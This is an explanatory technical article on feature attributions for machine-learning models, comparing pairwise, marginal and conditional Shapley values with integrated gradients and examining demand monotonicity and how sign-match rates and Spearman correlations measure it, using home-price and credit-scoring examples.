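# Monotonicity of feature attributions, and how it depends on the similarity of the instances compared

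## What does a feature attribution compare?

A feature attribution explains one prediction of a machine-learning model by dividing it among the model's inputs. Usually it divides the difference between two predictions, and each input's share may be positive or negative. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that lenders, health services and public agencies rely on attributions to justify decisions to the people they affect and to guide the staff who review them.

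For example, a model of home prices is a function $f$ that takes a list of numbers about a home (its floor area, the quality of the building, the level of traffic noise) and returns a predicted price. Each number is a feature. The home whose predicted price we want to explain is the *explicand*, written $x$, and the attribution of floor area is the part of that price that the method assigns to floor area.

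No home has a floor area of zero, so to see how floor area affects a home's predicted price, one has to replace it with another floor area and see how the prediction changes. The replacement value comes from a second home, or set of homes, called the *reference* and written $x'$. Many papers call it the baseline. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) trace the need for a reference to the way people assign blame to a cause by imagining it absent. For a network that recognises objects in pictures, they use an all-black image. Homes have no obvious equivalent. Estate agents value a home by comparing it with similar homes that sold recently, and in *From Abstract to Actionable*, Xu, Chau and Burden (2025) borrowed this practice to explain a model of home prices in King County, Washington.

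An attribution describes the model and gives little information about the housing market. If floor area is attributed 120,000 dollars, an extension would not necessarily add that much to the sale price. Attributions can be interpreted causally only under assumptions about how the data arose, and studies rarely state these assumptions, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*.

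### Splitting the difference between two homes

Suppose a toy model has just two features, floor area $a$ in square feet and a grade $g$ for the quality of the building, and predicts a price in dollars of

$$f(a, g) = a\,(100 + 20g).$$

The explicand has 2,000 square feet and grade 8. The reference has 1,500 square feet and grade 6. Crossing the two homes gives four predictions:

| Floor area | Grade | Predicted price (dollars) |
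|---|---|---|
| 1,500 | 6 | 330,000 (the reference) |
| 2,000 | 6 | 440,000 |
| 1,500 | 8 | 390,000 |
| 2,000 | 8 | 520,000 (the explicand) |

The task is to divide up the 190,000-dollar difference in price between the first row and the last. Starting from the reference, changing the floor area first raises the price by 110,000 dollars, and changing the grade afterwards adds 80,000. If the grade changes first, it adds 60,000 and the floor area then adds 130,000. Both orders are legitimate, but they give different results because, in this model, an extra square foot adds more to the price of a better building.

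The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 to divide the winnings of a cooperative game among its players, averages each feature's contribution over all orders. The value for floor area is (110,000 + 130,000) / 2 = 120,000 dollars, and the value for grade is (60,000 + 80,000) / 2 = 70,000 dollars. The two add up to the whole gap of 190,000 dollars because the steps in each order add up to that gap.

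For $d$ features the general formula is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

$N$ is the set of all features, and $S$ is a subset that leaves out feature $i$. The *value function* $v(S)$ is the prediction when only the features in $S$ have their explicand values and the rest count as absent. The term in brackets is the change in $v$ from adding feature $i$ to $S$, and the fraction in front is the chance that exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$ in a random order. With two features, both weights are 1/2, so the formula matches the calculation above. The number of subsets doubles with each added feature, so software for large models usually estimates the sum from a sample.

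When the reference is a single home, a *matched feature*, one with the same value in both homes, gets an attribution of zero because replacing a value with itself doesn't change the prediction. Switching the explicand and the reference also reverses the sign of every attribution without changing its size.

Much of the popularity of Shapley's formula comes from a uniqueness theorem. It is the only rule under which the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never contributes gets nothing, and the shares for a sum of two games are the sums of the shares. But the theorem takes the value function $v$ as given, without specifying how to derive it from a model. Sundararajan and Najmi (2020) argue in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that the many ways of doing so make the uniqueness result meaningless.

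### What takes the place of an absent feature

The toy calculation used the simplest value function. Absent features take their values from one reference instance:

$$v(S) = f(x_S,\, x'_{\bar S}),$$

where $\bar S$ stands for the features outside $S$. The result is the *pairwise Shapley value*, also known as baseline Shapley. It is cheap to compute, and anyone can see what the explicand is up against. It also depends heavily on the reference, a weakness that Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, list against it in their catalogue of Shapley variants.

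A second option is to draw the reference at random from the data and average:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}\bigl[f(x_S,\, x'_{\bar S})\bigr].$$

The draw from the data $D$ does not depend on the features in $S$. If the explicand's floor area is kept and its grade is absent, the replacement grade may come from a cottage or a mansion. This gives the *marginal Shapley value*. Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, prove that it equals the average of the pairwise Shapley values over the same references, so a marginal attribution shows only the mean of many two-home comparisons.

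The third option does pay attention to the kept features:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr].$$

If we keep a home's floor area of 2,000 square feet, the *conditional Shapley value* draws the missing grade only from homes of that size. Unlike the marginal method, it can credit a feature that the model never uses. In an example from Merrick and Taly, a hiring model uses only the applicant's sex, and every good lifter in the population is male. For a man who lifts well, the marginal method gives 0.10 to sex and nothing to lifting. The conditional method gives 0.05 to each, because knowing that someone lifts well is enough to know that he is male.

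In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue that whether that is a fault depends on the purpose. They trained a model of loan default and let hypothetical applicants reset their highest-ranked features to the average, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster with marginal rankings, because conditional rankings placed some features that the model hardly used near the top. They also simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and conditional values were better at identifying those 40.

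Conditional values are also hard to estimate accurately. With continuous features, almost no two homes have exactly the same values. Sundararajan and Najmi show that in the extreme case, where each of the explicand's values is unique in the data, all features receive equal attributions regardless of the model, because fixing any single feature leaves the explicand as the only match. One can count near matches instead, but the attributions then depend on how close a match must be.

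Readers cannot always tell from a software package's name which version of an attribution it computes. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) note in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the widely used program KernelSHAP is defined conditionally but calculated marginally in practice.

### Homes that could not exist

The two middle rows of the table describe hypothetical homes. This is harmless in the toy case, because a home of 2,000 square feet and grade 6 is ordinary. But if the explicand is a mansion with six bathrooms and the reference is a 600-square-foot flat, one of the crossings is a 600-square-foot home with six bathrooms. The model will return a price for it, but the training data contained nothing like it, so there is no reason to expect that price to be right. Such an artificial combination is called an *off-manifold input*,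 where the manifold is the region of feature space in which real data lie. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) gives the example of a handwritten digit that keeps some of its pixels and has the rest filled in from other images. The result is not a digit. Combining features in this way would be justified only if they were independent.

Combining feature values from two instances sometimes produces an impossible input. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three features, the third being the product of the first two. Replacing only the third breaks this rule, which held for every training example. A home-price model that takes the area above ground, the basement area and their total would have the same problem. Kumar and colleagues also cite work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminated on real records but not on spliced ones, so that the attributions looked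 fair.

Pairwise and marginal values both rely on such mixtures. Conditional values are meant to avoid them, but they can credit features the model doesn't use, and they require modelling how all the features depend on one another. Kumar and colleagues reasonably call this choice a catch-22.

### Integrated gradients

Another widely used method reaches the explicand by a different route. *Integrated gradients*, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced for neural networks, changes all the features together, in proportion, along the straight line from reference to explicand. At each point on the line it takes the gradient, the rate at which the prediction rises with feature $i$, and adds these rates up:

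$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The number $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the explicand. The home halfway between the two toy homes has 1,750 square feet and grade 7. These attributions also add up to the difference between the two predictions.

The reference and the explicand can be seen as opposite corners of a box with one dimension per feature. Each Shapley order follows a path along the edges, changing one feature completely before the next. Integrated gradients follows the straight diagonal. Sundararajan and Najmi connect the two methods by splitting each feature's change into many tiny steps and treating each step as a separate player. As the steps shrink, the random paths concentrate around the diagonal, and for a smooth model the Shapley calculation converges to integrated gradients.

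In the toy model both methods give 120,000 and 70,000 dollars, but they agree only because the model multiplies two features. They differ for the cube of a sum, $(x_1 + x_2)^3$, with the reference at zero and the explicand at (5, 1). Integrated gradients splits the total of 216 into 180 and 36, in the same 5 to 1 ratio as the features, while the Shapley value gives 170 and 46. For a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, with the reference at zero and the explicand at (1, 3), integrated gradients attributes the whole output to the first input, while the Shapley value attributes half to each. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective.

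The diagonal avoids the crossed corners of the box, but inputs along it can still be unrealistic. For example, a feature that codes the city as 1 or 0 has the value one half midway between a home in Bellevue and one elsewhere. The method also needs a model with usable gradients, which rules out ensembles of decision trees, a common choice for tabular data such as home records.

### The same home against another reference

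In the toy model, the explicand is still the home of 2,000 square feet and grade 8, with a predicted price of 520,000 dollars, but the reference is now a home of 2,400 square feet and grade 7, with a predicted price of 576,000 dollars. The same averaging now gives floor area an attribution of −100,000 dollars and grade +44,000 dollars. Floor area previously had the larger of two positive attributions, and only the reference has changed. If the data contained just these two references, the marginal attribution of floor area would be +10,000 dollars, which is not close to its attribution in either comparison.

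Attributions in real models also depend on the references. Merrick and Taly explained a prediction that a highly educated person was unlikely to earn over 50,000 dollars a year. Education's attribution was +0.08 against one group, with 28 per cent of the references, and −0.47 against another, with about 2 per cent. The average over all references was −0.01, which would lead most readers to dismiss education as irrelevant. The contrast is sharper because Merrick and Taly formed the groups by clustering the attributions, but they were explaining the same prediction throughout.

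Attributions for the same feature can also agree in sign but differ greatly in size. For one King County home of 1,360 square feet, Xu and colleagues report a floor-area attribution of −$97,000 by the marginal method, −$316,000 by the conditional method, and −$27,000 against a comparable home 430 square feet larger. Only the last figure is relative to a specific floor area.

Even a new random draw of references can change which features rank highest. Hwang and colleagues ran the same explanation program twice on one rejected loan application, with the same model. The top features were credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration in the first run, and savings, checking account and credit history in the second. Some of that variation may come from the sampling of subsets, which they could not fully control.

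Sarpong and Commey sum up the role of the reference with the question "Compared to what?" For a linear model, where each feature has a fixed slope $\beta_i$, Chen and colleagues give the marginal Shapley value as $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$, where $x_i$ is the explicand's value and $\mu_i$ is the feature's average in the reference data. If the slope for floor area is 150 dollars per square foot, a home of 2,000 square feet gets an attribution of +75,000 dollars for its floor area when the reference average is 1,500 square feet, and −75,000 dollars when it is 2,500. Any expectation about the sign of that attribution, or about whether it should rise with floor area, therefore has to start from the *feature difference*, which is the explicand's value minus the reference's.

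## Why should a feature's attribution rise when the feature rises?

Suppose a model's predicted price for a home never falls when we increase the floor area and leave the other features alone. People read the attribution of floor area as how much the home's size adds to its predicted price, relative to the reference. A larger size adds at least as much as a smaller one, so the attribution should never fall when the floor area rises. This expectation can serve as a sanity check, because a fall would mean that something has gone wrong.

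The argument holds only if the model behaves as described and the attribution measures the effect that people take it to measure, and neither is certain.

People usually base their expectations about a model on their expectations about the world. Xu and colleagues drew on knowledge of the housing market, expecting floor area and grade to raise a home's price and traffic noise to lower it, without specifying dollar amounts. But a model may have learned a different relationship, sometimes for good reason. Homes with more bedrooms tend to sell for more, partly because they are larger. If the floor area stays the same, an extra bedroom makes the other rooms smaller, so a model might reasonably learn that it lowers the price. An attribution that fell with each extra bedroom would then describe the model correctly, but it would look like an error to anyone who assumed that bedrooms add value.

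In some fields, people build the expectation into the model. *Can I Trust the Explanations?* (Chen, 2023) gives the example of credit scoring, where one more overdue payment should never lower a borrower's predicted risk of default. Chen treats this as a matter of fairness as well as good sense, since otherwise the model could favour the borrower with the worse record. Some models satisfy such a rule by construction, so any violation in their attributions must come from the attribution method. Ordinary models can violate the rule themselves, as did a credit-scoring network that Chen trained without it.

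### Enlarging one home or comparing many pairs

The expectation comes in two forms. In the *level form*, we raise one feature of the explicand and keep the reference fixed. In the toy model, the explicand of 2,000 square feet and grade 8 had a floor-area attribution of 120,000 dollars against a reference of 1,500 square feet and grade 6. If we raise the explicand's floor area to 2,500 square feet, the attribution rises to 240,000 dollars, as expected.

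The *difference form* uses many pairs of real homes. For each pair, we calculate the attribution of floor area and the difference in floor area, then check whether larger differences go with larger attributions. Xu and colleagues plotted their pairwise attributions this way for floor area, grade, traffic noise and a view of Lake Washington. For methods without a single reference home, they had to plot attributions against the feature's own value, which doesn't show whether a home is larger or smaller than the homes it is compared with.

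The two forms can give different results because real homes differ in many features at once. A second pair from the toy model has a reference of 1,000 square feet and grade 2 and an explicand of 1,600 square feet and grade 3. The feature difference is 600 square feet, 100 more than in the first pair, but the attribution of floor area is smaller, at 90,000 dollars, because an extra square foot adds less to the price of a poorly built home. This happens even though the toy model's output always rises with floor area and the Shapley calculation is exact.

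Both attributions have the right sign, because the explicand is the larger home in each pair and its floor area gets a positive amount. The difference form therefore requires the right signs and, more demandingly, the right order. A linear model meets both requirements because each attribution is the feature difference multiplied by the same slope. With other models, the order requirement can fail even when nothing is wrong.

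### An axiom from cost sharing

The level form has a precise version called *demand monotonicity*, which comes from the economics of cost sharing. Moulin (2002), in *Axiomatic cost and surplus sharing*, credits Shapley's 1953 work with opening up the theory of cost-sharing rules. For example, several towns might share a waterworks whose total cost depends on how much water each town demands, with a rule that divides the cost among them. Demand monotonicity requires that a town never pays less when it asks for more water and the other towns' demands stay the same. Without it, a town might cut its bill by ordering water it didn't need.

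Sundararajan and Najmi carried the axiom over to attributions, with features in place of towns, the model in place of the cost and attributions in place of the bills. Let $\phi_i(x, x')$ be the attribution of feature $i$ for explicand $x$ and reference $x'$. Suppose the model never falls as feature $i$ rises, and let $x^*$ be the same as $x$ except for a higher value of feature $i$. Demand monotonicity then requires that

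$$\phi_i(x^*, x') \ge \phi_i(x, x').$$

The argument from incentives does not apply to features, which have no bill to reduce. Sundararajan and Najmi are concerned that a reader who sees an attribution fall as the feature rises may wrongly conclude that the model's output falls too.

The axiom also helps single out one attribution method. Friedman and Moulin (1995), in *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, studied rules that satisfy Shapley's conditions on sums of games and on players who never contribute. The only such rules that are also demand monotonic and independent of the units of measurement are the *random order values*. Under these, agents join one at a time and each pays the cost it adds, averaged over the possible orders with fixed probabilities. Treating interchangeable agents alike makes all orders equally likely, which gives the Shapley value. Sundararajan and Najmi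 use this result to derive a uniqueness theorem for pairwise Shapley values.

They obtain a matching theorem for integrated gradients by replacing demand monotonicity with *proportionality*. This axiom requires attributions to be proportional to the feature values when the model depends only on the sum of the features and the reference is zero. This is why integrated gradients divided the cube of a sum in the ratio 5 to 1. Friedman and Moulin show that no rule of the kind they studied can satisfy both proportionality and demand monotonicity.

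The uniqueness theorems are in dispute. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) object that in cost sharing the total cost never falls as demands rise and no agent pays a negative amount, whereas a machine-learning model's output can fall as a feature rises and negative attributions are normal. Sundararajan and Najmi had tried to bridge this gap by writing any model with bounded slopes as the difference between two functions that never decrease, but Lundstrom and colleagues still consider the uniqueness claims invalid. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) repeat the criticism in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*. The dispute is about whether another method could satisfy the same axioms. Pairwise Shapley values satisfy demand monotonicity either way, and the proof is short.

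### Why pairwise Shapley values satisfy the axiom

The pairwise Shapley value of feature $i$ is a weighted average of terms of the form

$$f(x_i,\, x_S,\, x'_{\text{rest}}) - f(x'_i,\, x_S,\, x'_{\text{rest}}).$$

The two predictions in each term differ only in feature $i$. If $x_i rises and nothing else changes, the second prediction stays the same, because it uses the reference's value of feature $i$. The first prediction cannot fall, because the model's output never falls as feature $i$ rises. So no term can fall, and since all the weights are positive, neither can their weighted average.

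In the toy model there are two terms, one for grade 6 and one for grade 8. When the explicand grows from 2,000 to 2,500 square feet, the predicted price rises from $440,000 to $550,000 at grade 6 and from $520,000 to $650,000 at grade 8. The prices to subtract remain $330,000 and $390,000. The grade 6 term therefore rises from $110,000 to $220,000 and the grade 8 term from $130,000 to $260,000, so their average doubles.

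The same reasoning applies to the attribution's sign. If the explicand's value is above the reference's, no term is negative, and if it is below, no term is positive. Sundararajan and Najmi note that marginal Shapley values also satisfy demand monotonicity, because they average attributions that never fall when the feature rises. But their sign isn't guaranteed to match whether the explicand is larger or smaller than a particular home, because the references usually include both larger and smaller homes.

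The proof assumes that the model's prediction never falls as the feature rises at any of the crossed inputs, including unrealistic ones. A model's prediction might rise with floor area for every home ever sold in King County but fall with it for some small homes with six bathrooms. The attribution to floor area could then fall as floor area rises.

Demand monotonicity also covers changes to only one feature at a time. Suppose a model adds 60,000 dollars to a home's price if the home has a sewer connection and at least two bathrooms, and counts upstairs and downstairs bathrooms as separate features. The reference has no bathrooms and no sewer connection. An explicand with a sewer connection and one bathroom on each floor needs all three features to qualify, so each gets 20,000 dollars. With two bathrooms on each floor, either floor's bathrooms would be enough. The prediction stays the same,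 but the attribution for each floor's bathrooms falls to 10,000 dollars, while the sewer connection's rises to 40,000.

Economists have studied the same problem in cost sharing, where a rule is *group monotonic* if, whenever a group of agents all raise their demands, at least one of them pays no less than before. According to *On demand responsiveness in additive cost sharing* (2004), neither of the cost-sharing rules behind pairwise Shapley values and integrated gradients has this property. This matters for the difference form because two homes rarely differ in just one feature.

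### Conditional Shapley values and correlated features

Conditional Shapley values can break the axiom even for a linear model. In an example from Sundararajan and Najmi, the model is $f(x, y) = 100x + y$ and the data contain three equally likely instances:

| $x$ | $y$ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 101 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |

The average output is about 67.3. For the explicand with $x = 1$ and $y = 0$, fixing $y$ first raises the expected output by 32.7, because the only instance with $y = 0$ has an output of 100. Fixing $x$ first raises the expected output to 100.5, the average for the two instances with $x = 1$, and fixing $y$ then lowers it by 0.5. The attribution of $y$ is the average of 32.7 and −0.5, or about +16.1.

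Now $y$ rises to 1 while $x$ stays at 1. The two instances with $y = 1$ have an average output of 51, so fixing $y$ first lowers the expected output by 16.3. Fixing it second raises the expected output by 0.5. The attribution of $y$ falls by 24, to about −7.9, even though the model's output rises by 1.

The correlation between the features causes this. In these data, every instance with $y = 0$ has $x = 1$, and $x = 1$ adds 100 to the prediction. Most of the attribution of $y$ therefore comes from its correlation with $x$. The marginal method ignores this correlation and gives $y$ an attribution of −0.67 when $y$ is 0 and +0.33 when $y$ is 1, an increase of exactly 1.

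Whether this counts as a fault depends on the purpose, as *True to the Model or True to the Data?* argued about conditional values in general. The value +16.1 might suit someone who wants to know what a low $y$ indicates about an instance in this population. The argument for monotonicity does not apply to that use, because it concerns the effect of $y$ on the model's output with everything else held fixed. It is also unclear how often the problem arises in practice. Sundararajan and Najmi saw no significant failures of demand monotonicity when they explained models of disease progression in 442 people with diabetes, although they found in the same study that conditional values violate other axioms.

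### Integrated gradients and the moving diagonal

Integrated gradients can fail for a different reason, which has nothing to do with correlations in the data. Chen takes a counterexample from Friedman and Moulin:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \frac{x_1 x_2}{x_1 + x_2}.$$

This is also the formula for the combined resistance of two resistors in parallel, and for positive inputs it rises with each of them. Let the reference be zero, with an output of zero, and keep $x_2$ at 1. Raising $x_1$ from 1 to 3 has these effects:

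| | $x_1 = 1$ | $x_1 = 3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Integrated gradients, $x_1$ | 0.25 | 0.1875 |
| Integrated gradients, $x_2$ | 0.25 | 0.5625 |
| Pairwise Shapley, $x_1$ | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| Pairwise Shapley, $x_2$ | 0.25 | 0.375 |

Only $x_1$ changed, and the output rose by 0.25. But integrated gradients lowers the attribution of $x_1$ and raises the attribution of $x_2$ by more than 0.25.

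The attribution can fall because moving the explicand also moves the straight line that leads to it. On the line from zero to (1, 1), the slope of the output with respect to $x_1$ is 1/4 at every point. On the line to (3, 1), where $x_1$ is always three times as large as $x_2$, the slope is only 1/16. The feature difference is three times as large but the slope is a quarter of what it was, so their product is lower. In general, the attribution of $x_1$ rises until $x_1$ equals $x_2$ and falls after that. The Shapley calculation avoids this because its paths run along the edges of the box. When $x_1$ rises, the part of each path that runs in the direction of $x_1$ stays in place and gets longer.

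Integrated gradients and baseline Shapley give the same attributions on many models. *Comparing Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients for Local Explanation* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) proves that they agree on any sum of smooth functions of single features, even if the model also contains plain products of features. The toy model of home prices is one example. On such models, integrated gradients must satisfy demand monotonicity because it gives the same attributions as the Shapley value. More complicated interactions, such as $x_1 x_2^2$ or the larger of two features, can make the methods disagree. Feng and colleagues also compared the methods at 100 points on neural networks fitted to simulated data, and judged the differences to be modest. They did not test for demand monotonicity, so their results are only indirect evidence that serious failures are uncommon.

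### Is a weaker axiom enough?

Chen proposes a weaker requirement called *average individual monotonicity*. If the model's output never falls as a feature rises, and the feature's value in the explicand is at or above its value in the reference, the feature's attribution must not be negative. Pairwise Shapley values satisfy this by the argument about signs. Integrated gradients satisfies it too, because its attribution is the feature difference multiplied by an average of slopes, and both are nonnegative under these conditions. In the resistor example, the attribution of $x_1$ falls to 0.1875 but stays positive.

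Lundstrom and colleagues had introduced a similar axiom, *non-decreasing positivity*, to repair the uniqueness argument for integrated gradients. It forbids negative attributions when the output never falls on any route that moves every feature steadily from its reference value to its explicand value. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn reason that no feature then lowered the output by having the explicand's value instead of the reference's. For smooth models, they show that the methods satisfying this axiom and three standard ones are exactly those that average over such routes. These methods include the Shapley value, which uses edge paths, and integrated gradients, which uses the diagonal. They all share the guarantee about signs, but not all of them satisfy demand monotonicity.

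Chen's argument against always requiring the stronger axiom starts with the choice of reference. When we raise $x_1$ from 1 to 3, we have in mind a change from the old explicand, but both attributions are still measured from zero. To learn what the increase did, we can use the old explicand as the reference. In the resistor example, comparing (3, 1) with (1, 1) gives $x_1$ the full increase of 0.25 under either method, because only $x_1$ differs. A lender could similarly compare a borrower's record this month with last month's. The weaker axiom then guarantees that an additional overdue payment never gets a negative attribution.

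This is a good argument, but the example that Chen adds to it does not work as intended. The model is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(0.2x_1 + 0.1x_2,\ 0.3),$$

where $x_1$ counts payments more than two months late, $x_2$ counts payments between one and two months late, and the output is a probability of default with a ceiling of 0.3. The reference is zero. At (1, 1) the attributions are 0.2 and 0.1. Chen accepts that $x_1$ should get at least 0.2 at (3, 1). But a borrower at (0, 4) also reaches the ceiling, without any of the longer delays. From that borrower's position, Chen argues, a longer delay adds nothing extra, so at (2, 2) the two kinds of delay should get 0.15 each. That would be less than the 0.2 that $x_1$ got at (1, 1), and Chen counts this as a violation of demand monotonicity.

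However, demand monotonicity applies only when one feature rises and the others stay the same, and both features rise between (1, 1) and (2, 2). The point (2, 2) should instead be compared with (1, 2), where pairwise Shapley and integrated gradients both give $x_1$ an attribution of 0.15. The axiom would therefore allow $x_1$ an attribution of 0.15 at (2, 2). Both methods actually give 0.2 to $x_1$ and 0.1 to $x_2$ there, and on this model both satisfy the axiom everywhere above the reference.

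Chen has a better argument, which is that the advantage of pairwise Shapley values comes with a drawback: they can make a less important feature appear to matter more. In the model $\log(1 + 10x_1 + 9x_2)$, one more unit of $x_1$ always adds more than one more unit of $x_2$. For the explicand (4, 1) and a reference of zero, the pairwise Shapley values are about 2.7 and 1.3, or roughly 0.7 per unit of $x_1$ and 1.3 per unit of $x_2$, which reverses the order of importance. Integrated gradients gives about 3.2 and 0.7, or 0.8 and 0.7 per unit, which is the correct order. Chen warns that if the features were longer and shorter payment delays, a borrower could conclude from the Shapley values that the longer delays do less harm.

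The choice between the axioms should depend on which comparison people will make. A borrower who receives two explanations a year apart, both against the same reference, will naturally read a lower attribution for overdue payments as a sign of improvement. The weaker axiom allows the attribution to fall even if the number of overdue payments has risen and nothing else has changed, in which case that reading is wrong. Someone who compares one home with another sees only one attribution for floor area, so the weaker axiom is enough. It ensures that a larger floor area never counts against the home, provided the model never lowers the price as floor area increases.

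## How is monotonicity measured?

In the difference form of the check, attributions should have the right signs and the right order. For one feature across many pairs of homes, the *sign-match rate* measures the signs and *Spearman's rank correlation* measures the order. *Shapley in Context* (2026), on models that read financial text, also separates the two requirements. The word "stable" must get a positive attribution, and the more positive word "strong" must get a larger one.

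### The sign-match rate

For each pair, Xu and colleagues divide a feature's attribution by the difference in that feature. For floor area and grade, which they expect to raise the price, a pair is a match if the result is positive. For traffic noise, a pair is a match if the result is negative. The sign-match rate is the percentage of pairs that match. In the toy model, the first pair had a floor-area attribution of 120,000 dollars for 500 extra square feet, or 240 dollars per square foot, so the pair is a match.

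Marginal and conditional methods do not use a single reference home, so Xu and colleagues compute the floor-area attribution for each home in a pair, then divide the difference between the two attributions by the difference in floor area.

The rate is easy to interpret, but it ignores the size of the attributions, so an attribution of $1 counts as much as one of $100,000. The rate should also be compared with a suitable baseline, since attributions with random signs would match in about half of the pairs.

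### Spearman's rank correlation

To calculate Spearman's coefficient, we rank the pairs by feature difference, from the most negative to the most positive, and rank them again by attribution. The coefficient is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two sets of ranks:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_k (r_k - \bar r)(s_k - \bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_k (r_k - \bar r)^2\,\sum_k (s_k - \bar s)^2}}.$$

Here $r_k$ is the rank of pair $k$ by feature difference, $s_k$ is its rank by attribution, and the bars denote averages. The coefficient is 1 if the two orders are the same, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. When no two values are equal, it simplifies to a formula that many papers give, among them *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026):

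$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k (r_k - s_k)^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of pairs.

Ranks are useful because an attribution can rise with the feature without rising in a straight line. Suppose the feature differences are 100, 200, 300, 400 and 500 square feet and the attributions are 1, 2, 4, 8 and 100 thousand dollars. The attribution rises at every step, so Spearman's coefficient is 1. The Pearson correlation of the raw numbers is only 0.75, because the last attribution is far from a straight line through the others.

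Equal values each get the average of the ranks they occupy. If two pairs tie for second and third place, both get rank 2.5, and we have to use the longer formula. Ties are common for features such as grade that take only a few whole-number values, and they can keep the score below 1 even when the attributions never decrease as the difference grows. For example, differences of 1, 1, 2 and 2 grades with attributions of 10, 20, 30 and 40 give a coefficient of 0.89. Grade may therefore score lower than floor area only because its scale is coarser.

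The two measures can disagree in either direction. In this table, the differences are in square feet and the attributions are in thousands of dollars:

| Feature differences | Attributions | Sign-match rate | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| −400, −100, 100, 300, 500 | −60, −5, 30, 20, 90 | 100% | 0.9 |
| 100, 200, 300, 400, 500 | −10, −5, 5, 10, 20 | 60% | 1 |

In the top row, every sign is right, but 100 extra square feet get a larger attribution than 300. Two pairs are therefore each one rank out of place, and the coefficient is 1 − (6 × 2)/(5 × 24) = 0.9. In the bottom row, the order is perfect, but two homes that are larger than their references get negative attributions for floor area. Adding 15 to each attribution in that row would correct both signs without changing the ranks, so the correlation would stay at 1.

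Pairwise Shapley values could produce the bottom row only if the model's predicted price fell as floor area increased at some of the crossed inputs. A high rank correlation can therefore hide the kind of error the check should catch.

Xu and colleagues use the sign-match rate to compare attribution methods and Spearman's coefficient to study the effect of similarity. They call both measures a monotonicity rate. They don't name the two quantities the coefficient relates when they introduce it, but these are presumably feature difference and attribution.

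### Matched features

Xu and colleagues count a zero attribution on a matched feature as a sign match, so every pairwise method gets these matches automatically. Adding four matched pairs to the bottom row of the table raises the sign-match rate from 60 to 78 per cent, although two of the five informative attributions still have the wrong sign.

Other methods don't have this advantage. Suppose two toy homes both have 2,000 square feet, but one is grade 6 and the other is grade 8. Against the reference of 1,500 square feet and grade 6, their floor-area attributions are 110,000 and 120,000 dollars, respectively. These attributions correctly reflect that the model values space more in the better building. But the pair counts as a mismatch because the attributions differ while the floor areas don't.

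Matched features also affect the rank correlation. Suppose four pairs have differences of −2, −1, 1 and 2 and attributions of −1, −2, 2 and 1. Each pair is one rank out of place, and the coefficient is 0.6. Now add four matched pairs, which all sit at (0, 0). They share the average rank of 4.5 in both lists:

| Feature difference | Rank | Attribution | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 1 | −1 | 2 |
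| −1 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| 0 (four pairs) | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| 2 | 8 | 1 | 7 |

The coefficient is now 35/37, or about 0.95, although the explanations have not improved. The original pairs are still in the wrong order, but the zeros have pushed the negative and positive pairs further apart, so an error of one rank lowers the coefficient less.

Matched pairs can also lower the score. Adding four of them to the bottom row of the earlier table lowers the coefficient from 1 to 0.56, because the two negative attributions now rank below the zeros while their feature differences rank above them. As the number of matched pairs grows, the coefficient approaches $2p - 1$, where $p$ is the share of the other pairs with the right sign (provided none of their attributions is exactly zero). With enough matched pairs, Spearman's coefficient becomes another measure of signs. The obvious remedy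 is to leave matched pairs out, or to report the score with and without them.

### Which pairs go into the calculation

Attributions with the right signs can produce a fairly high correlation even without matched features. Suppose the explicand has the larger floor area in half of the pairs and the smaller in the other half, and every attribution has the same sign as the difference in floor area. If the attributions are randomly ordered within each half, the coefficient averages about 0.75 in a large sample. It stays above 0.5 even if their order within each half is completely reversed. Pairwise Shapley values have the right signs if the model's output never falls as the feature rises, so for such a model a score of 0.75 need not mean that larger differences get larger attributions.

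This support disappears if the differences cover only a narrow range on one side of zero, a problem that statisticians call *restricted range*. Here are seven pairs from the toy model, in which the two homes in each pair have the same grade:

| Difference in floor area (square feet) | Grade of both homes | Attribution of floor area (dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| −1,000 | 7 | −240,000 |
| −500 | 7 | −120,000 |
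| 450 | 9 | 126,000 |
| 500 | 7 | 120,000 |
| 550 | 5 | 110,000 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 240,000 |
| 1,500 | 7 | 360,000 |

The coefficient is 0.86 for all seven pairs but −1 for the three pairs whose floor areas differ by 450 to 550 square feet, even though the model and the attributions are the same in both calculations. Over the full range, floor area varies so much that it largely determines the order of the attributions, while within the narrow range the building's grade determines it. Two groups of pairs can therefore get different scores only because their feature differences are spread differently.

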